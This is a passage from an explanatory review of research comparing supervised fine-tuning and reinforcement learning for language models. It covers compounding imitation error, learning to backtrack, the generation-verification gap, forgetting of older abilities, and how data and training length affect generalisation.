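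In the older formula ε is a given, while this one limits the chance of a mistake anywhere in the answer. If the expert always answers a prompt in the same way, the model in the example departs from the expert in at most 0.34% of its answers. That is roughly 0.003% per step for a 100-step answer and 0.0003% for a 1,000-step answer. The rates can be this low because a longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from, and a transformer, the usual kind of language model, uses the same parameters at every step. In Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case, by contrast, learning what to do in one situation doesn't help in any other.

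The guarantee requires a model that can match the expert, which SFT often lacks. In distillation, for example, the student is often much smaller than the teacher. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors can then grow with answer length again. Suppose the best candidate model has a D² of 0.0001, which puts its score within 1 point of the expert's on a 100-point scale. For answers of 1,000 tokens, minimising the SFT loss can select a model whose D² is about 1,000 times larger. The guarantee then allows a score up to 32 points below the expert's.

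Changing the loss helps only to a degree. Rohatgi and colleagues show that any objective that sums a separate loss for each token can multiply D² by a factor of order H, including the objectives used when an expert corrects the learner. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this, but the known method for extracting it takes too much computation to be practical. RL with a single score for the whole answer isn't an objective of this kind, so the theorem doesn't establish whether it does any better.

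Imitation errors are a bigger problem for robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with task length when it must choose a precise quantity, such as a steering angle, even if the machine it controls is stable. It also finds that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of situations prevent this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) contrasts these results with milder ones for tasks with a fixed set of actions. The milder results are more relevant to language models because they choose from a fixed vocabulary.

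### No practice at dead ends

A reasoner may also have to backtrack from a sensible approach that it couldn't have known would fail. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that SFT on perfect solutions doesn't teach a simple model to backtrack efficiently, while RL does.

They represent reasoning as a search for a route through a graph. The route starts at a fork with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K stages ending in a leaf, and one leaf is the target. At each stage, L parallel edges join the same two points, so it makes no difference which edge the model takes. A wrong branch looks like the right one until the model reaches the leaf, and then it has to go back to the fork.

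The model in the proof is a table of probabilities for the next move given the last one. Its only memory is that last move, which fixes its position and the direction it is facing. After pretraining, it picks at random from all the edges at its current point. Suppose L is 5. After crossing a stage, the model can take one edge onward or any of five edges back across the stage, so it continues with probability 1/6. At the start of a stage, it can take any of five edges onward or one edge back, so it continues with probability 5/6.

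For SFT, Wei and Kim use only shortest paths to the leaves. For a model in position s, the slope of the loss for a move a is

d(s) · [π(a|s) − p(a|s)],

where d(s) is the frequency of that position in the demonstrations, π(a|s) is the model's probability for the move and p(a|s) is the demonstrator's. In forward-facing positions, training pushes the probability of continuing towards 1. Backward-facing positions never occur on a shortest path, so d(s) is zero there and the model's behaviour stays exactly as it was after pretraining.

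As the model retreats from a dead end, it passes two points in each stage. It keeps retreating with probability 5/6 at one and 1/6 at the other. Whenever it turns around, its training leads it forward to the same dead end, and it has to start retreating again.

In RL, the model generates its own routes and receives 1 for reaching the target minus a penalty for every step. It visits dead ends, is penalized for the steps it spends there, and learns to keep going back until it reaches the fork. In the proof, every route continues until it reaches the target, so every route earns the 1 and the model learns only from differences in the length penalty. Wei and Kim expect that a limit on the number of steps would have a similar effect. Early in training, the reward can favor the wrong move when the model is facing backward in the middle of a branch, because it may be returning from a dead end or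 may have turned round by accident on the right branch. As forward moves become reliable, accidental turns disappear and the reward favors the right move.

After training, the RL model's search time is of order WK, while the SFT model's is at least of order WL^K. With W = 3, L = 5 and K = 10, and ignoring constants, that is 30 steps against about 29 million. Wei and Kim's more detailed formulas give an even larger gap. The RL model takes roughly 4WK steps, or about 120, while the SFT model takes about 1.6 billion steps to escape a single wrong branch. That escape time grows by a factor of (L + 1)²/L, or 7.2, with each extra stage.

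For comparison, the standard formula for random walks gives about 4,000 steps for the pretrained model on the same graph. SFT on perfect solutions therefore makes the search far slower. It removes the model's uncertainty about going forward without reducing its uncertainty about going back.

SFT succeeds if the demonstrations include retreats. Wei and Kim prove that a pretrained model fine-tuned on the RL model's routes, including dead ends, also finds the target in a time of order WK. In a simulation with six branches of six stages, they taught the correct retreat at a random fraction of the backward-facing positions, and the search time fell as the fraction rose. In this model, SFT fails entirely because of what the demonstrations contain, not because of the SFT loss.

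This model is very different from a language model, partly because its moves don't depend on which leaf the prompt names. A model that could read the target might learn from the same shortest paths to choose the right branch at the fork, and then it wouldn't need to backtrack. In the proof, both models have to search blindly, so the result applies best to problems where even a good reasoner can't tell in advance which approach will work.

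A language model can also see what it has already written. Wei and Kim show how much this could matter by adding a search program that remembers the model's moves and stops it from making the same one twice. This cuts the SFT model's time to order WKL, or 150 in the example, compared with 30 for RL, which removes almost the whole gap between them.

The table also treats every position separately, whereas training a neural network on one situation changes its behaviour in others. Ordinary pretraining text includes people noticing and correcting errors, so a language model doesn't start out retreating at random. Wei and Kim ran RL on a one-layer transformer and on graphs with uneven branches. The transformer did slightly better than 4WK steps, but they had initialized it with the same probabilities as the table.

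Evidence from language models partly supports the argument. Sun and colleagues' models, which learned from long solutions containing checks, did well on new topics, as the argument predicts. But adding errors and a checker's messages to the card-game demonstrations didn't keep Chu and colleagues' SFT models from failing, so seeing mistakes is evidently not always enough. Zhang and colleagues' fixed "Wait" did harm, which suggests that a model must also learn when to backtrack.

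### Checking is easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues begin by asking why a two-step method of training on human preferences usually works better than a direct one. Both methods use pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The direct method trains the language model on the pairs. The two-step method trains a reward model on the pairs, then uses RL to train the language model to write answers that earn a higher reward. But the reward model is trained only on the pairs, and the answers that the language model writes during RL contain no new human judgements. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. So the two-step method has no more information about human preferences than the direct one, and may have less.

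The puzzle gets worse, because Swamy and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the two routes produce the same model. Both use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The longer route uses the reward model's score as r(y). The direct route uses the language model's own log probability for the answer, log π(y|x), so fitting the formula to the pairs trains the language model.

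Suppose there are only two possible answers, and people prefer A to B 80% of the time. Direct training fits this preference when σ(log π(A) − log π(B)) = 0.8, which holds when A is four times as probable as B, so π(A) = 0.8. A reward model fitted to the same data scores A higher than B by log 4, or about 1.39. RL with a bonus for variety then makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the answer's reward, so A is again four times as probable as B.

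The theorem's key assumption is that the available reward functions are exactly the log probabilities of the available language models. It also assumes that training finds the best solution each time. Under these conditions, the best model for a reward r = log π is π itself, so training through a reward model produces the same model as direct training. Real systems seem close to meeting the first assumption, because a reward model is often the same network as the language model with a different final layer.

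The SPIN method treats demonstrations as good answers and the model's own answers as bad ones. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simplified version makes the same average update as plain SFT. Sampling from the model therefore doesn't help by itself, and any benefit must come from the scores.

They then compared the two routes on a summarisation task, using the open Pythia models. The direct route was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. Unlike SimPO, it measures each answer's probability relative to the starting model. In the other route, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the same human judgements and training settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version trained on its own ranked summaries won clearly. A further round of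 this training also improved a model already trained with DPO, without new human data.

This set-up rules out some explanations and weakens others. Both versions had the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, which counts against the idea that RL does better by staying closer to it. Nearly tripling the training set with extra prompts barely changed the result, whereas more samples should have helped further if the model's own samples made optimisation easier. Swamy and colleagues also built a narrow dataset in which all the summaries came from the SFT model. The extra round after DPO still brought an improvement, which weakens the explanation that reward models make better use of varied data.

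They did find that reward models generalise better than language models trained on the same pairs. An ordinary reward model was more accurate on new pairs from the same source than one that had to compute its score from token probabilities, and it was better at picking the best of many new summaries. It is unclear from this result why the ordinary reward model did better, since both models started from the same network and learned from the same data.

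Swamy and colleagues argue that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one, which they call a generation–verification gap. In the card game from Chu and colleagues' experiments, checking that (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 equals 24 takes three operations, but finding that formula from an ace, 3, king and 6 means searching up to 7,680 combinations of order, operators and brackets. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. A few successful routes are enough to teach a judge that good routes reach the exit without passing through walls, but a walker has to know which way to turn in every cell.

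If simple functions need less data to learn, the reward model will be reliable sooner than a language model trained directly. RL then only has to search among language models that are best for some simple reward, while direct training searches among all language models. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training would give the same result if its search were limited in the same way, but the only known practical way to do this is to train a reward model and then use RL.

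This also explains why the theorem's equivalence is misleading. A score built from token probabilities has to reflect, at each token, how well the unfinished answer could still turn out, whereas a reward model evaluates only the finished answer. Each can be converted into the other in principle, but deriving the token probabilities from the reward requires solving the RL problem.

Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation in several ways. Reward models much smaller than the language model picked summaries almost as well as reward models of equal size, and larger ones did no better, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. The advantage shrank to at most about 1 percentage point when the task was to write two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge. It disappeared when they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary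 shares, in order, with a reference summary. A reward model would have to memorise the references to predict that score, and a model that had memorised them could write them out. An extra pass of direct training still raised the score a little, so the models hadn't reached the limit of the task.

The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one kind of task and fairly small models. Swamy and colleagues say they can't rule out that the other explanations contribute. They also predict that the gap will vanish with unlimited data, because enough examples would show the language model what to write in every situation. In their experiments, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as they varied the amount of data, which they attribute to having far too little data for the gap to close.

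The puzzle also takes a different form in mathematics and code, where a program can check answers against a known solution. The program isn't derived from the demonstrations, so each check can add information. RL with a verifiable reward may therefore beat SFT simply because it has access to the right answers. A fair comparison would give SFT the same checker, for instance by using it to filter the model's own attempts. Any advantage RL still had would need another explanation.

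### Where the predictions differ

All three arguments imply that RL will often do better than SFT on flawless demonstrations, but their predictions differ when researchers change the data or the task.

| Change | Compounding error | No practice at dead ends | Easier checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many more flawless demonstrations | Gap closes if the model can match the expert | Gap stays | Gap eventually closes |
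| Demonstrations with wrong turns and repairs | Gap narrows | Gap closes | No special benefit |
| Longer tasks | Gap grows if the model can't match the expert | Gap grows if wrong turns show only late | Gap grows if checking stays simple |
| Judging as hard as writing | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | Gap disappears |

The explanations differ most clearly over flawless demonstrations. In Wei and Kim's graph, a model learns no more about retreating from a billion shortest paths than from one. If easier checking is the whole explanation, enough flawless demonstrations would make RL unnecessary. The second row suggests a more practical test, in which researchers could keep the number of demonstrations fixed and vary the share that contain a wrong turn and a repair. A large improvement from raising that share would favour the argument about dead ends or the one about compounding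 error. If raising it made no difference, easier checking would look more likely.

Some existing tests can't distinguish between the arguments. Two-word summaries were as easy to write as to check, but they also left almost no room for errors to compound. The ROUGE-L test is a little more informative because the summaries kept their normal length. But whatever causes a model's mistakes, a reward model that can't predict the ROUGE-L score can't train the model to avoid them.

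In the letter puzzle from Abdulsalam and colleagues' study, repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers eventually fell behind RL. None of the three explanations fits this result well, because this form of SFT trained the model on its own text and used a checker, and the successful attempts could include recoveries from wrong turns. Unlike RL, it did not use failed attempts.

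## Why does supervised fine-tuning erase older abilities?

SFT damages older abilities mainly because it trains a model on text it would rarely write itself. Fitting that text requires large changes to the model, and demonstrations of a new task contain nothing that would protect its older abilities. RL usually does less damage because it trains the model on its own answers. When SFT examples stay close to what the model already does, SFT can do nearly as well as RL, and in one small experiment it did better. The data therefore seem to matter more than the loss function, although nobody has fully explained how learning one task harms performance on another.

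### The cost of repeated updates

After fine-tuning a model once, a developer can check which abilities it lost and decide whether the gain was worth it, but monthly updates may cause new losses each month. Safety training can also weaken reasoning, and a guard model that learns to detect a new harm can lose the ability to detect older categories.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) imitated such a series of updates by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images and text, on seven sets of questions about images, one set after another. The subjects included school science, geometry and pathology slides. The last two columns below show MMMU and MMLU-Pro, broad tests of academic knowledge that were not used in the training.

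| | Average accuracy on the seven tasks | Average fall from each task's best score | MMMU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.5 | – | 52.1 | 47.5 |
| SFT, one task at a time | 54.0 | 10.4 | 40.1 | 30.6 |
| SFT, all tasks together | 62.9 | – | 47.8 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, one task at a time | 60.0 | 2.3 | 54.2 | 48.3 |

By the end of the series, the SFT model's score on school science had dropped from 95.2% to 76.1%, while the GRPO model's had dropped from 95.6% to 93.0%. SFT on all the tasks together still lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 14 points, so training in sequence explains only a small part of that drop. In a shorter series with a smaller model, mixing in 25% old examples reduced SFT's average drop from 4.4 points to 2.8, compared with 0.4 for GRPO.

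The comparison has weaknesses. Lai and colleagues ran each long series only once, and they used a learning rate for SFT ten times the one for RL. GRPO also learned less than SFT on some tasks, ending at 41.3% on pathology against 62.2% for SFT. A model that barely changes will forget very little, so a fair test has to compare models that have learned the new task equally well. RL methods also differed in how well they protected the model, and one of them, ReMax, lost 12 points on MMLU-Pro.

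### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models on each task with different settings. They plotted each model's score on the new task against its score on older ones, and drew a curve through the best trade-offs for each method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and the older tasks included common sense, general knowledge, following instructions and coding. They also trained OpenVLA-7B, a model that controls a robot, to pick up a can in simulation, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

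Scores on the older tasks stayed nearly flat as the new skill improved with RL, but fell with SFT. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of older abilities. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of these abilities at first but lost them quickly as they approached high accuracy on the new task. Larger models didn't fare better, as SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

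To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task that they could run to completion hundreds of times. They trained a small network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any digit of the same parity counted as correct, so for a picture of a 4 the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used two labels for even digits and two for odd.

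The best predictor of forgetting was KL(base‖new), the distance from the original network to the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task. In the toy task, runs with RL and with both versions of SFT fell along the same curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). KL in the other direction did almost as well (R² = 0.93), while measures of how far the network's weights had moved reached at most 0.58. The relationship was looser in the language models (R² = 0.71), which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noisy estimates of both accuracy and distance. A developer can calculate the KL without data from the older tasks, which is useful because nobody can list everything a language model can do.

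A small example shows how two equally accurate models can lie at different distances. Suppose the original model answers a question wrongly with probability 0.6, correctly in wording A with probability 0.3, and correctly in wording B with probability 0.1. The nearest model that is always right keeps the 3:1 ratio between the wordings, with 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Its distance from the original, in natural units (nats), is

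KL(new‖base) = 0.75 ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92.

A model that copies a demonstrator who always writes B is also always right, but its distance is ln(1/0.1) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

These figures are for KL(new‖base), but the experiments used KL(base‖new) as the predictor. KL(base‖new) is infinite if the new model never gives an answer that the base model sometimes gives. If each new model instead has a 1% chance of giving each such answer, the distances are 2.09 and 3.25, and the order stays the same.

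RL tends towards the nearer solution because the model writes the text it is trained on. In 100 attempts, the original model writes about 30 correct answers in wording A and 10 in wording B, and training on those 40 reinforces the wordings in that proportion. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to the always-correct model with the smallest KL(new‖base). They call this tendency RL's razor. The proof assumes that each round's fit is nearly exact and that the model belongs to a mathematically convenient family, which generally doesn't include neural networks. Yue and colleagues found that RL narrows the range of a model's answers, which also suggests that real training doesn't preserve the proportions exactly.

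Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this predictor of forgetting also causes it. For each digit, they calculated the mix of correct labels closest to the original network's own output. They then trained the network on those labels with ordinary SFT, and it forgot less than it did with RL. The distribution the network learned therefore mattered more than the training algorithm. They could construct these labels only because the task has ten possible outputs, and a language model has far too many possible answers for the same calculation.

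Results from language models fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues saved the answers that a model wrote during RL and used them for SFT. The resulting model gained slightly less than the RL model and forgot only slightly more. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results for two models trained with SFT on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT, which is from a different model family than Qwen3-32B, forgot across a much wider range of tasks than Qwen3-14B-Base. The Qwen student even beat the RL models on a set of difficult science questions. But the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned, so it may also have had more abilities to lose.

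### On-policy text or wrong answers?

Unlike SFT, RL trains on text the model writes itself and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Researchers disagree about which difference protects older abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. 1–0 Reinforce, which learns only from the model's own right answers, behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, which learns from right and wrong answers the model didn't write, behaved much like SFT. This suggests that training on the model's own text protects older abilities and that learning from wrong answers adds little protection.

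Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other tasks. They tested SFT on answers from a larger Llama model against two RL methods, GRPO and REINFORCE, a simple method that doesn't compare each answer with the group's average. This table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first figure in each cell is the gain on the training task in percentage points, and the second is the average loss on other tasks, where a negative number is an improvement.

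| Training task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Number puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Models trained with REINFORCE learned much less from the puzzles than those trained with GRPO, but they didn't forget more. Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT runs train on the starting model's own correct answers. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in these runs, but they then didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

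The penalty that many RL methods place on drifting from a reference model doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Shenfeld and colleagues left it out, and in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments removing it changed little. When Lai and colleagues removed it, average accuracy on the seven tasks fell only from 60.0% to 59.5%, but training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. When the model was prompted to reason, its score on a test of whether it reports objects that aren't in a picture also fell from 86.6 to 74.2, so the penalty may still protect some abilities.

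Shenfeld and colleagues present their result as evidence against the view, which they attribute to Lai and colleagues, that learning from wrong answers prevents forgetting. Lai and colleagues give a different explanation in the June 2026 version of their paper. GRPO learns nothing from prompts on which the rollouts all succeed or all fail, so the model changes only where it has something to learn and some chance of learning it. SFT pushes the model towards the example answer every time, even if the model already knows it or can't yet use it.

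The comparison of four methods doesn't rule out this explanation, because 1–0 Reinforce also learns nothing from a prompt on which every attempt fails. Self-SFT is harder for Lai and colleagues to explain. It also leaves out problems that the starting model can't solve, yet after training on general knowledge, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 14 points on other tasks with Self-SFT, compared with 0.5 with GRPO. Leaving out those problems is evidently not enough to preserve older abilities. Lai and colleagues mainly show that a model learns steadily from problems it can sometimes solve and poorly from those it can't, but they don't measure how each kind affects older tasks.

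Training on text written by the current model seems to matter more. Chen and colleagues also tested Iterative-SFT, a version of Self-SFT in which the current model writes new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Qwen models trained this way matched or beat standard SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. Self-SFT uses the same loss and checker but keeps the same answers throughout, so by the second pass the model is learning from text an earlier version of itself wrote.

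### Why "mode-covering" training doesn't protect old abilities

SFT covers only what is in its training data, and the data contain only the new task. This explains the results above, which seem odd because the usual description of SFT as mode-covering and RL as mode-seeking suggests that SFT should preserve more. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses this effect in a model that mixes two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. With only new examples, the SFT loss is lowest when the old curve has a weight of exactly zero. If a fraction λ of the examples comes from the old behaviour, the best weight for the old curve is λ.

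The same analysis gives RL a target that includes the old behaviour, as in RL with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that such comparisons therefore depend on the chosen targets as well as the direction of the KL. A proof that training with reverse KL causes less forgetting may depend largely on a target that already contains what the model should keep.

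Chen and colleagues ran a similar simulation and found that forgetting also depends on the starting model. If the model is a single bell curve, it can reach the new behaviour only by stretching or moving away from the old one. In this case, SFT lost 64% of the overlap with the old behaviour and RL lost 70%. If the model starts with two curves, one of which covers the old behaviour, RL can move the other towards the new task and leave the first almost unchanged, while SFT shifts weight between them and loses 12% of the overlap. Language models are probably closer to the two-curve case because they can do many different things. But RL also began to lose the old behaviour as the new task moved farther from the second curve, which suggests that its advantage will be smaller for skills that are very different from anything the model can do.

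### Where distance fails as a predictor

In a separate experiment, *GFT* (2026) found, as Shenfeld and colleagues would expect, that SFT moved a small mathematics model farthest from its starting point and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO kept the model close. Chen and colleagues found a weaker link. Across two small models, three methods and three training tasks, the correlation between KL(base‖new) and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

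The rule distinguished RL from SFT but not one kind of SFT from another. After training on general knowledge, the Self-SFT version of Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. The version trained on another model's answers had a higher KL, 9.2, but lost 11.9 points. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

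*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a clearer exception, in which the RL model had the larger KL but still kept more of its old skill. Two models' answers on a new task can move equally far from the original model's answers while different parts of their internal computation change, and a measure of the answers alone can't detect that difference. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a large shift on the new task would disrupt old knowledge.

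### A skill that peaks early

Forgetting usually means losing an ability the model had before fine-tuning, but a model can also lose a skill it picked up earlier in the same run. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found this in Chu and colleagues' card game, where the values of the face cards change between training and testing. During SFT, Llama-3.2-11B did best under the new rule at checkpoint 140 of 1,100, and Qwen-2.5-7B at checkpoint 120 of 800. After that, their scores fell under the new rule but kept rising under the training rule.

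Two kinds of learning seem to compete during fine-tuning. By about checkpoint 50, the Llama model had learned the answer format. Its arithmetic then improved, which helps under either rule, but it also became more likely to read a king as 10 regardless of the prompt. Many hands also have several correct solutions, and the SFT loss trains the model on one formula, which makes the others less likely.

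RL after SFT recovered much of the lost skill but never beat the best SFT checkpoint. It helped Llama only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, roughly where the model solved 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. Outside that range, successes or failures were too rare for stable learning.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from an overlapping team, gives scores for one set of runs. Llama's accuracy under the new rule fell from a peak of 17.5% to 9.0% by the end of SFT, then rose to 15.4% after RL. Qwen's fell from 19.7% to 17.1%, then returned to 19.7%. The scores fit a test of 234 hands, the number in the later paper. On a test of that size, Qwen's fall and recovery are only six hands each. Each peak is also the best test score among many checkpoints, so it overstates how well that checkpoint would do on new hands.

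Even so, Chu and colleagues compared RL with SFT that had probably run well past its early peak, so some of RL's advantage came from when they stopped SFT. Stopping at the peak is hard because the loss on the training task keeps falling afterward. A developer would need a test with changed rules to find the peak, and in practice nobody knows in advance which rules will change.

### What changes inside the model

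A low score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model has lost knowledge. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on number puzzles, the share of its chat answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT but was 42.0% after RL. A score of zero looks more like a habit that spread to every prompt than the loss of everything the model knew about conversation. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a little retraining, or a carefully chosen prompt, restored abilities that had seemed lost.

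Shenfeld and colleagues therefore compared the models' internal representations instead of their answers. They gave the original and fine-tuned models random paragraphs from Wikipedia and measured how closely each fine-tuned model's pattern of similarities between paragraphs matched the original's, with 1 meaning an identical pattern. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, though both had learned the new task about equally well. The difference can't come from the format of the answers, because the models didn't give any in this test.

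In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained SFT and RL versions of the same models on the same mathematics data. Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, but only to 76.1% after RL. They then compared the models' internal activity using a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the activity of several models with one shared list of features. Most features appeared in both the original and the fine-tuned models. But SFT added many features that were almost unique to the SFT model, and some of the original model's features nearly disappeared. The new features formed early in training and then changed little. RL made fewer and milder changes, and the features that distinguished the RL model kept shifting until late in training.

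They also looked for features behind RL's gains outside mathematics. They took questions that the RL model got right and the original got wrong, and found 16 features in Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in the RL model across all five test subjects. Switching these off made the RL model fail on 20% to 44% of the questions, and boosting them in the original model let it solve 13% to 56%. These figures probably overstate the features' importance, because on questions chosen this way the RL model can only get worse and the original can only get better. Even random changes would turn some wrong multiple-choice answers into right ones. However, Shi and colleagues also saw both effects on two tests they hadn't used to find the features, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

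*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* examines attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. With light training on a new task, SFT and RL did similarly little damage to the heads that supported an old skill. As training became more intensive, SFT concentrated the new behaviour in fewer heads than RL did (about 265 against 295) and seemed to overwrite part of the mechanism behind the old skill.

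Jin, Luan and colleagues split each weight matrix into a set of directions and the amount by which the matrix stretches its input along each one. Restoring the stretching amounts from an earlier checkpoint had almost no effect on accuracy. Restoring the directions partly recovered Llama's skill under the new card rule, but helped Qwen much less. However, the directions had rotated by about the same amount throughout SFT and RL training, so the amount of rotation can't explain why one method causes more forgetting than the other.

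## How much of the gap comes from the data and the length of training?

Much of the gap disappears when models are fine-tuned on better demonstrations and for longer. In recent experiments, models fine-tuned only on mathematics solutions improved at science and programming, and SFT sometimes matched or beat RL. These results refute the claim that the SFT loss can only produce memorisation. But training on ordinary sets of worked solutions still transfers poorly to other tasks, and the demonstrations that led to the best transfer came from models already trained with RL.

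### A dip before the gains

In Huan and colleagues' experiment, SFT on mathematics did little to improve other kinds of reasoning, except planning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested whether such training had stopped too soon. They used the same base model as Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base, and the same teacher, Qwen3-32B. The teacher generated long chains of thought for 20,480 mathematics problems, and an automatic checker removed solutions with wrong final answers.

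Training for one pass through the data reproduced the weak transfer. Accuracy rose from 14.7% to 44.3% on the 2024 AIME, but only from 37.5% to 42.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. With a fifth of the learning rate, the programming score also fell.

After eight passes, the model scored 66.0% on the AIME and 55.1% on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, it went from 44.1% to 63.3%. (The paper's appendix puts the starting score at 41.8%.) Ren and colleagues then ran the training with three random seeds. The averages show that the model became much worse at most tasks before it became better:

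| Updates | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 (one pass) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 66.0 | 63.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

The last column helps explain the dip. The model learned to write at length before it learned to reach a conclusion. After 20 updates, its average response to a science question was 23,300 tokens long, and the test cut responses off at 32,768, so many probably never reached an answer. On one geometry problem, the model at update 40 derived an equation it couldn't solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. At update 640, it solved the problem in two ways, got different results, and then found and corrected its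 arithmetic error.

Repeating examples seems to matter, in addition to the amount of training. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes through 2,500 examples with a single pass through 20,000, using the same number of updates of the same size. The model that saw fewer examples more often did better on the AIME (61.7% against 48.0%), GPQA-Diamond (59.9% against 46.8%) and LiveCodeBench (51.7% against 45.4%). Sixteen passes did no general harm as long as the learning rate shrank towards the end. When the researchers doubled the learning rate and held it constant, scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics.

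Jin, Luan and colleagues saw the reverse in the card game, where accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then declined. The card-game demonstrations are short and easy to fit, so further training mostly reinforces the old rule. A chain of thought of several thousand tokens takes much longer to learn. A developer can't tell from the number of passes through the data alone whether a model has had too little SFT or too much.

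The dip and recovery also appeared with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, with programming problems in place of mathematics, and in the Granite-4.1-8B model. But Granite never recovered its ability to follow instructions, and its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. Gemma3-27B rose from 8.2% to 50.3% on GPQA-Diamond, but guessing would give 25%, so much of that gain must come from learning to state an answer in a form the test software can read. The Qwen3-14B results are more convincing because that model started well above chance.

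### What the demonstrations contain

Ren and colleagues kept the training schedule fixed and changed the data. One variant removed the chain of thought from the teacher's solutions and kept only the final write-up. Another used solutions to the same problems from NuminaMath, a popular dataset whose human-written solutions are short and sometimes skip steps. A third had nothing to do with competition mathematics. It contained Qwen3-32B's long chains of thought for Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base:

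| Demonstrations | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long chain of thought | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, final write-up only | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long chain of thought | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

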